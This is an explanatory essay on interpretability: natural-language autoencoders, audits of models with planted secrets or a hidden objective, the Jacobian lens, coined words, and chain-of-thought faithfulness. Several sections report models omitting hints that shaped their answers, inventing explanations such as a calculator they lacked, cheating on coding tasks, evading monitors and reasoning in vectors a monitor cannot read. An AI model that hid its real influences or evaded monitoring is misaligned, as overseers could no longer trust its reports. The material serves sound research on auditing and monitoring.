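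Later training gives the verbalizer little reason to drop such habits, because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the penalty on drifting from the warm start favours its initial style. With $V_0$ again for the verbalizer after the warm start and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the best possible verbalizer $V^*$ satisfies, for any two texts $t_1$ and $t_2$ with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$,

$$\frac{V^*(t_1 \mid h)}{V^*(t_2 \mid h)} = \frac{V_0(t_1 \mid h)}{V_0(t_2 \mid h)} \times e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

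Suppose the warm start makes "the text turns to taxes" 50 times as likely as "the text discusses taxes", and the reconstructor does equally well with either. The two phrases then earn equal rewards, so training leaves the first 50 times as likely. A reader might take "turns to" to mean that the model represented a change of subject, when it was only a phrase the summariser used often. The same could happen with words for motives, such as "wants" or "suspects".

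The warm start can affect the plausibility of an NLA's claims as well as their style. Denamganaï describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner (2026), who trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and varied only the explanations used in the warm start. One NLA started from ordinary explanations and another from implausible ones. Their final FVEs were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. But during reinforcement learning, the share of claims that a language model judged plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% for the first NLA and rose from 0.08% to only 0.7% for the second.

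Two NLAs can thus score about equally well on their training measure while their descriptions of the same activations contain very different claims. Denamganaï notes that the judge's accuracy is an open question. The tenfold difference is more trustworthy than either percentage because the same judge evaluated both NLAs.

Anurin (2026) found that the NLAs released for open models largely summarise the prompt. A reconstructor for one model could use descriptions that another model's verbalizer had written, though this reduced performance by the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of what those descriptions convey is therefore not specific to any one model.

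### Same text, different secrets

The best way to test whether a description reports the model is to change only the model. Torrielli and colleagues did this by fine-tuning three copies of each of four open models to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever saying the word. They then applied each original model's NLA verbalizer to that model's copies, with no further training.

The prompts asked for the secret but contained none of the three secret words, and the descriptions stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. On identical text, the descriptions stated a copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at 2.8% at most. Because the text and the verbalizer were the same for all three copies, the difference must have come from the activations rather than from text inversion or the verbalizer's own knowledge or habits.

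This is much stronger evidence than the PersonaQA results, but the task was also easier. Each copy had a single secret, which may have affected its activations almost everywhere, whereas the PersonaQA models had learned hundreds of facts. The verbalizer also already uses the word "Moon", but it would have had to spell out "Braiseroast", which was not in its training data. Research that Denamganaï cites has found that the way models with planted behaviours are trained can affect how easy they are to interpret.

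The result also doesn't show that the secret was privileged, because these models' replies contain hints and an auditor might guess the word from a conversation. Denamganaï cites work on other models with secrets, where writing the first words of a model's reply and letting it continue revealed more than methods that read its internals. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, tools that only converse with the model beat tools that read activations, including activation oracles. A description can therefore be correct about the model and still give an auditor no information they couldn't get with less effort.

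Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide further evidence that NLAs can describe models they weren't trained on. Across four models, they found that an NLA generally works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model, though reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model. They also combined activations to form analogies like "Paris minus France plus Italy". The descriptions mostly named the word that completes the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted one. No prompt had produced these combined activations, so there was no single source text to recover. But the verbalizer might have completed the analogy itself, by inferring "Rome" from "capital" and "Italy".

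### A hidden objective

In the most ambitious test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model that Marks and colleagues (2025) had trained to pursue a hidden objective. AI agents had to find the root cause of the model's bad behaviour, and those with an NLA succeeded more often than those with other tools. Earlier methods had needed the data that taught the model its objective, but agents with an NLA could succeed even when that data was left out of both the investigation and the NLA's training.

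This seems to rule out that the verbalizer simply learned about the objective from text. But both halves of an NLA normally start as copies of the model under study. If that was also true here, the verbalizer started with whatever information the audited model's weights held about the objective. It would then resemble the verbalizer that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the fantasy people, which could name those people's favourite foods when the target model had no information about them.

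An auditor who only wants to know whether the model has a hidden objective may not mind which copy of the model reveals it, because the objective is in the model's weights either way. The difference matters much more to someone who wants to know whether the objective was active at a particular moment, such as while the model was refusing a request. That person could take activations from a version of the model without the objective and give them to the same verbalizer. If the descriptions still mentioned the objective, the verbalizer would be the source.

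## Internal states for which there may be no words

A verbalizer may leave something out because of its training or its guesswork, or because the state is hard to put into words. "There are no words for it" can mean at least three things. A state is *unreportable* if the network that holds it can't put it into words. It is *unnamed* if existing language has no word or short phrase for it. It is *inexpressible* if no finite text that a person could use would convey it.

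A network may be unable to report a state that we can describe in words. The network that controls a heater can't report anything, yet "the network estimates 17.3 °C" describes its state exactly. Something can also lack a name in a language and still be expressible in it. The Dutch word "gezelligheid", an example from *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), has no English equivalent, but one can explain it in English as a feeling of warmth and cosiness, and sometimes friendship, in company.

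| Claim about a state | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Unreportable | The network uses the information, but its answers don't reflect it, however people ask |
| Unnamed | Existing words and short phrases predict the state's effects worse than a longer description or a set of examples |
| Inexpressible | People still can't recognise the state or predict its effects, however much text they read about it |

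The last claim, that no finite text could convey certain internal states, is by far the hardest to establish because it concerns every possible text. An activation of 4,096 numbers, for example, can be printed in full, and the printout is a finite text. So the claim is interesting only if "convey" means that readers can use what they read.

### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the states that Claude can report. Their tool was the Jacobian lens, which also produced the word lists for the Dallas prompt. The lens's matrix for layer $\ell$ contains the derivatives of the final-layer activation at position $t'$ with respect to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at the same or an earlier position $t$, averaged over positions and over a thousand prompts:

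$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The word scores for an activation are then

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. The *J-space* consists of activations that are positively weighted sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

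In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Variance is a poor guide to importance, though, as the small "yes" or "no" component showed. The researchers asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's vector for each concept into a J-space part, which accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping one concept's J-space part for another's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders at the same strength did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers also held the J-space part fixed.

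That result follows partly from the method, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on words. Another experiment provides stronger evidence. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the lens's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and its answer for a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when its task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The swap therefore didn't simply push the model towards French words, since that would have affected the continuation too. The model seems to represent the language in one form for answering questions about it and in another for writing it.

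### Suppressing the J-space

To find out what Sonnet 4.5 can do without these states, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Even with the widest range of layers, the model did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, and finding answers in a passage. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

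Difficulty alone doesn't determine which tasks need the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things Claude does without it. But trivia questions without multiple-choice options were among the tasks where Sonnet fell below Haiku. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks need the J-space.

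Information outside the J-space can still become reportable. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right places, yet the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. Swapping the forties for the sixties then changed the answer to 65 but didn't change where the model broke lines. If a model fails to report a state when asked one question, that is weak evidence that the state is unreportable. Sperling's viewers had likewise taken in letters that they didn't name.

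Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry about content that an NLA can't verbalize, such as an implanted trigger that a model can't state. An NLA's verbalizer normally starts as a copy of the model, so it might be unable to state the trigger either, which would be a serious problem for an auditor. But whoever implanted the trigger could presumably describe it in words, so the example concerns what models can report rather than what language can express.

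### The other nine tenths

The lens identifies states by their average effect on single tokens, so it can miss states that are easy to describe. It therefore can't show that the remaining 90% of the variance can't be described in words.

Suppose a state raises the score of "Paris" by 0.8 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 0.8 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens doesn't show "Paris", although the state strongly affects the word's score in every context. The lens also works poorly for concepts that span several tokens, as "photoperiodism" showed. Finally, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related.

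The 90% also depends on the limit of about 25 tokens. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so the lens's directions may span the entire space. If they do, a sum of thousands of tokens, each with a positive or negative weight, could reproduce any activation exactly. The remainder is what a short list of single tokens fails to capture, and there is little reason to expect such a list to capture much.

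Some of what lies outside the J-space is easy to put into words. When the researchers compared SAE features with the lens's directions, the features outside the J-space mostly tracked syntax and bookkeeping, such as parts of speech and line lengths. This sample is biased, though, because a feature that nobody could describe would be hard to recognise as tracking anything.

The lens's own output may contain better candidates for unnamed states. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues could not interpret the top words at some positions. They don't know whether these words come from noise, concepts without single-token names, or real content they failed to recognise.

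Even readable words can mislead. When the model read a list of 80 animals, nearly all 80 names appeared in the lens after it had read only the first few, including names it had not yet reached. The researchers think it more plausible that the model represented the category, which the lens can only display as many separate words, than that it kept track of 80 animals. A reader who took the list literally would mistake what may be a single representation for 80 separate ones.

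### Coining a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people need new words for machine concepts because people and machines divide up the world differently. Their argument is more modest than their title suggests, since they accept that any concept may have a natural-language description, though it could be long and awkward. They object that long descriptions are hard to reuse and combine. Someone without the word "house", for example, would struggle to form "houseboat".

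They also think new words reduce wishful interpretation. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity matched the sentiment of texts fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". This name can lead people to assume that the neuron tracks what they mean by sentiment. A coined name, such as "sentiment-M", would remind them that what the neuron tracks is probably different.

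The new word avoids adding meaning that the state lacks, but only by dropping nearly everything the old word implied. Nobody can predict anything from "the neuron tracks sentiment-M" until they learn what sentiment-M is. Like "that shade", the word depends on samples for its meaning. It can also impose a boundary that the state lacks, if the state varies smoothly and the word covers only part of its range. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim themselves point out that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

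*Neologism learning* teaches a coined word to a model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-it and trained only its starting vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In Gemma, that means training 2,560 numbers. The examples were 700 questions, each followed by "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the blank. Each question $x$ came with a response $y^+$ that showed the intended concept and a default response $y^-$ that didn't. Training looks for the vector $e$ that minimises

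$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y^+, y^-)\right]$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low if the model makes $y^+$ likely, both in itself and compared with $y^-$.

The researchers then asked Gemma what the new word meant. They put twelve open-ended questions to it, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into one description. They also asked for synonyms. To test the results, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the description or the synonym and measured how far the model's behaviour moved from its default towards the training examples:

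$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{default score}}{\text{training score} - \text{default score}}$$

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 25% |

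On average, a paragraph of ordinary English did nearly as well as the new word, and a single existing word did much worse. This is consistent with a concept that has no name but can still be described. However, the experimenters chose these concepts in advance, and English already has names for them, such as "flattery" and "brevity". The result therefore shows that a new word can express a familiar concept, but leaves open whether it could express an unfamiliar one.

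A high score also doesn't mean that the description is accurate. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, meaning it made the answers more wrong than the training examples were. It was an instruction to reply with things like a random word or a string of characters, which would produce wrong answers but isn't what "wrong" means. The descriptions may not be pure reports either. Gemini read Gemma's answers to the questionnaire, and the researchers suspect that for "like" it detected how often Gemma's answers used the word.

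In some cases, the text worked only for machines. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the new word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to one sentence. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that "a lack answer" means a short one. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. Because of them, a description may pass a test in which a model is the reader, such as an NLA's reconstructor, even if people can't understand it. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that a model asked about a coined word sometimes answers with another made-up word, which doesn't help a person understand the first.

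In an earlier experiment, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried to learn something from a model. They had a Gemma model score its own answers and trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the request was for an "extremely" good one in this sense, and 3.2 when it was for an "extremely not" good one. For a tiramisu recipe, the first kind of request produced an effusive answer and the second a refusal. The word therefore captures something of Gemma's standard, and people can learn a little about that standard by reading the answers, then put it in plain English, as in "Gemma marks refusals down".

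### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. It plays far better than any person, so it may well use concepts that chess players have no names for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such concepts and teach them to four grandmasters.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it chose with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction $v$ in its activations that favours the chosen one at every step $t$:

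$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations for the chosen and rejected continuations. Among the directions that satisfy this condition, they preferred those with few nonzero entries.

The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, then checked whether it chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The rest faced a novelty test, which a candidate passed if its direction was easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from its activations on human games. This eliminated 27.1% of them, leaving about 18 in every thousand of the original candidates. Passing the novelty test is evidence that a pattern is rare in human play, but not that people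 lack a word for it.

The grandmasters first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but on small numbers of puzzles. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the gains 5, 3, 2 and 1 puzzles. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players might have learned to expect surprising moves from AlphaZero in general. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other positions to test these explanations. But the scores may also understate what the players had learned, because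 they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

The teaching used only examples, with no verbal explanation of the concepts. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first sent it further forward, to provoke a pawn move that would weaken the opponent's king, and planned to bring it back to that square afterwards. The researchers describe the underlying concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, and exploiting weaknesses along the way. That description seems fair, but it would also fit many ordinary plans and wouldn't enable anyone to find the move. The same grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and in two of four afterwards.

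### Grasping a new word

A person who has grasped a coined word should be able to apply it to new cases, especially those where the nearest familiar word would be wrong. She should be able to predict what the network will do if someone strengthens or removes the state. She should also be able to combine the word with others, such as "slightly" or "not", as Evans's generality constraint requires. The neologism experiments tested Gemma on some of these abilities, but did not test people. The grandmasters had to apply what they had learned to new cases, but they had no word for it.

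The measure that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues used for models would work for people too. If the puzzle counts above are right, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. AlphaZero would score 52 by definition, so the lesson closed

$$\frac{24 - 13}{52 - 13} \approx 28\%$$

of the gap. One could run the same test with a written explanation, with examples, and with both, and see how much each adds.

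A person can understand a word's definition and still be unable to apply the word. In one experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word for answers that Gemini gives a noticeably higher probability than it gives a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when it was given five examples instead. The definition is short, exact and in plain English, but someone who understands it still can't look at two answers and tell which one Gemini would give the higher probability.

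This concept could be called inexpressible, but only relative to particular readers. With enough practice and feedback, people might learn to make the judgement, and a good guide to Gemini's habits might help them learn faster. The same doubt applies to the grandmasters' remaining 72%, since they saw only four worked examples of each concept. To show that a state is inexpressible, a study would have to find that the gap persists as explanations get longer and readers more expert. It would also have to specify the readers, because Schut and colleagues chose some of the world's best chess players precisely so that they might be able to grasp AlphaZero's ideas.

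## What chain of thought leaves out and adds

A model conditions on its chain of thought, so a sentence in it can be a step in the computation, a report on the computation, or both. An NLA's description of an activation, by contrast, affects the model that produced the activation only if somebody uses the text to steer that model.

### A step and a report

Suppose a model receives a question $x$, writes the reasoning $c$ and then gives an answer $y$. The probability of each answer is

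$$P(y \mid x, c)$$

The model's answer depends on the question as well as on the written reasoning, so the model can work out part of the answer directly from the question without writing that part down. In the extreme case, the probability of each answer is the same whatever the written reasoning is.

Some computations require the model to write text. In an ordinary model with 32 layers, a result that first appears at layer 20 can affect only layers 21 to 32 at later tokens, because information only moves up through the layers. To use the result in lower layers, the model has to write it out as a token. Finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas takes two short steps, which fit into one pass through the layers. A long calculation in which each step depends on the previous result does not fit, so the model has to write down intermediate results.

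Each role needs its own standard of faithfulness. The reasoning is faithful as a step if the answer depends on what the reasoning means. Changing "7 × 8 = 56" to "7 × 8 = 54" should carry the error through to the answer, while rewording should make no difference. The reasoning is faithful as a report if it correctly gives the main factors and steps that led to the answer. A model that has already computed the answer might write a correct account of how it did so without using that account. Another model might use every line of a written calculation but leave out that a hint in the prompt determined which calculation it wrote.

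### Carrying the one

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "the sum is near 92". The other worked out only the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get "the sum ends in 5". Claude answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

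The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. This is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5. But the explanation leaves out the rough estimate and adds a carried 1 and the sum 3 + 5 + 1, neither of which matched anything in the trace. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition by different processes. Its explanations imitate the ones in its training data, where people describe the method they learned at school.

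Claude gave this explanation after the answer, so it could only describe how Claude had reached it. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it could have used the written 1 to work out the tens, and the same words might have been an accurate description of its method.

The trace is not a complete record either. It comes from a replacement model that only approximates Claude, so it could miss a carry that Claude performs. The researchers say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The evidence for the last-digit path is stronger because they also intervened on it. When Claude was using the features for "6 and 9" to predict that a journal's year of publication was 1995, replacing them with the features for "9 and 9" changed the prediction to 1998.

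Text written before an answer can mislead too. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5. Claude can't compute this cosine directly. In one run, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the trace contained no sign of a real calculation. In another, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude divided the 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8, though it is about 0.76 in radians. Weakening the features for the 4, the 5 or the division moved the output away from 0.8. When the problem contained the square root of 0.64 instead, Claude did compute the root, and it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

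Claude goes on to multiply the 0.8 by 5, so the number is a real step in its calculation. But Claude misreports where the number came from, because it presents it as a cosine and omits that it came from the user's answer.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using an assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. The reasoning averaged about four sentences. In one test, they cut it off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. The score is roughly the share of answers that differed from those given with the original reasoning, averaged over all the places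 where they cut or altered the text. A score of 0 means that the changes never affected the answer.

| Task | Score, text cut short | Score, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
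| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The full reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60% of algebra questions but less than 10% of school science questions, as might be expected when the model gets 96% of the science questions right without it. Whether the written reasoning helps determine the answer therefore depends heavily on the task. It can also affect the answer without being useful, since on logic questions it often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

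Lanham and colleagues tested two other ways the text might help, apart from its meaning. Extra tokens could help by giving the model more passes through its layers, so they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy didn't rise. The exact wording might also carry a code, so they had a model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. Like the paraphrase test for NLAs, this is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but not against one that survives paraphrasing.

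Larger models relied on the text less. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Larger models also relied on the text less when doing addition, and reliance fell as the problems got easier. Low reliance shows that a model could have reached its answer without the text, but it is not evidence that the text is false. The researchers had no independent way to see how the model reached its answer.

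These models date from 2023, and current ones write far longer reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a newer experiment that corrupted individual steps and found that the steps' influence disappears 70–85% of the way through the text. That would be expected if a model has usually finished reasoning by then and is only restating its result.

### Influences the text omits

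To test whether a report is complete, researchers need to know of some influence independently of the report, and the easiest way is to plant one. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks, either by showing the models example questions whose correct answer was always option A or by having the user suggest an answer. Both methods made the models more likely to choose the planted option. The user's suggestion had the larger effect, lowering GPT-3.5's accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models justified the chosen option on other grounds. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the planted influence.

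In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering mention the hints they use. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For many kinds of hint, the rate was below 20%.

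A planted hint is an artificial influence, which a model might leave out as not worth mentioning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions without planting anything. They asked 15 leading models pairs of questions with opposite answers. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the correct answer was "yes", but the model answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these, its reasoning was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

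The researchers had 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met all of these conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On the whole group of similar questions, its answers leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%.
- The question it did worse on was the one where that leaning gave the wrong answer.

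GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%. DeepSeek R1 was unfaithful on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget on 0.04%, or two pairs. Giving Sonnet a much larger budget raised the rate slightly, because it then answered some questions it had declined with the short budget and gave made-up reasons for those answers.

The chains of thought omit the model's leaning towards "yes" or "no", and they often add claims that support it. Models gave one release date for a film when answering the first question and another when answering the second, and each date supported the preferred answer. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that the change of wording might affect which facts a model recalls. But their probes could partly detect the leaning in the activations before any reasoning began, which makes it more likely that the leaning shaped the facts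 the model gave.

The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but the test detects only contradictions, so it would miss a hidden influence that pushes a model consistently in one direction. Arcuschin and colleagues call consistency between answers necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They also report that models given hard mathematics problems sometimes reached a correct answer through an illogical step without acknowledging it. When asked about the same step in a separate run, the models classified it as illogical.

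More recent measurements of faithfulness vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 evaluation by Young in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open models and depended more on training method than on model size. It also cites a finding that reinforcement learning with rewards only for correct answers lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without changing accuracy. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a training objective that concerns only the answer doesn't require the model's account of that answer to be accurate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitoring is less reliable for the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, than for the previous one. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the testers told the model to evade monitoring.

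### When the answer needs the text

Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give the main argument for trusting the text at least to some extent. If a task needs more steps in sequence than the model's layers can perform, the model has to use the text as working memory, which people can read. Emmons and colleagues (2025) add that the known failures came from questions the models could answer without reasoning, so the text could be a justification for an answer already computed. They expect a monitor to work when the task requires the text. Baker and colleagues (2025) provide practical support, having found that reading the reasoning was a highly reliable way to catch models cheating on coding tasks.

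*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of what a model did. A model may do much of its work in parallel, as Claude did when adding 36 and 59, while its chain of thought presents a single line of argument.

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested cases where the answer does depend on the written reasoning. They gave four open models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families difficult tasks with many possible answers, including medical diagnosis. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% probability of giving the correct answer without written reasoning, so it could not have computed the diagnosis before it began to write. Then they removed one fact, such as the patient's sex,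 and measured how much the model's diagnostic accuracy fell.

Let $p_1$ be the share of correct answers with the fact and $p_0$ the share without it. The fact must have helped to produce at least this fraction of the correct answers:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex and 40% without it, $R$ is 0.2, so the fact mattered in at least a fifth of the correct answers. The texts should then mention its influence at least that often. If $\pi$ is the share that do, the score is $\pi / R$, capped at 1. A $\pi$ of 2% would give a score of 0.1.

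On one diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed the reasoning, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues explain this by noting that an answer may require written reasoning even when some of the influences on it do not. For example, a model might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, while the patient's age can affect the answer in a single pass and never has to appear in the text. They found omissions even when an influence could not be separated from the written computation, as might happen if it slightly biased many steps. They expect the text to reveal an influence reliably only when that influence needs many consecutive passes devoted to it. Emmons and colleagues probably tested influences of that kind,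 which would explain why their monitor did so well.

The result depends on counting a fact as a main factor if it raises the share of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points. A useful summary could arguably leave out a factor of that size. The method also can't show which individual answers the fact influenced. Although the 1% limit rules out an answer that was ready before the reasoning began, a model might settle on a diagnosis halfway through the text and use the rest to justify it.

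Even so, the experiment seriously weakens the inference that a model that needed to write also wrote down what mattered. A long plan that the model has to work out in text is still hard to hide. But the model can easily omit a preference that can change the answer in a single pass, so the absence of that preference from the text is poor evidence that it played no part.

### What choosing a word discards

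The text can also hold far less information than the model's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a token carries at most about 17 bits, while an activation has room for 65,536. Suppose a model is searching a road network from town A, which has roads to B and C, and represents both routes as equally promising. If it writes "B", the next input token contains no information about C. The model can still access earlier activations through attention, so C isn't necessarily lost, but it is missing from the written step.

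Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the choice. An ordinary model picks a token $w_t$ from the probabilities that its final activation $h_t$ gives, and its next input is that token's starting vector $E[w_t]$. Coconut feeds the activation itself back in:

$$\text{ordinary: } e_{t+1} = E[w_t] \qquad\qquad \text{Coconut: } e_{t+1} = h_t$$

If the towns are represented by unit vectors at right angles to each other, with $b$ for B and $c$ for C, the fed-back vector could be $(b + c)/\sqrt{2}$. Its dot product is about 0.71 with $b$ and with $c$, and 0 with any other town's vector. The next pass can then follow the roads out of B and C at the same time.

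*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) found this pattern in small models trained to decide which points in a graph can be reached from a starting point. After $i$ steps, the fed-back vector was much more similar to the vectors of points within $i$ steps of the start than to those of more distant points. Among the points within reach, it was most similar to the most recently reached. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for why training produces this pattern. In a simplified two-layer model, the preference for following any one link stays limited during training, so the model keeps several paths open.

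This can save a great many steps. According to *MUX* (2026), a model with two layers can solve such a problem in as many continuous steps as the network's diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between its points. With written tokens, the comparable figure grows with the square of the number of points, although it describes the best method known and doesn't prove that there is no quicker one. If every town has roads to two new towns, ten continuous steps would be enough to search ten levels. Writing out each town on the way would take

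$$2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 1{,}024 = 2{,}046$$

names. Reasoning in vectors isn't better at everything, though. In the original experiments with GPT-2, Coconut solved 97% of a set of logic puzzles that required search, compared with 78% for written reasoning, but only 34% of school mathematics problems, compared with 43%.

Language can describe these vectors. For example, "The model is considering B and C equally" accurately describes $(b + c)/\sqrt{2}$. Information is lost when a single word is used as the next input, because this forces a choice between B and C that a report on the same state doesn't have to make. So this kind of reasoning is more a problem for monitoring than for the expressive power of language. A monitor can read written reasoning directly, but it would need a probe or a verbalizer to interpret the vectors, and either can introduce errors.

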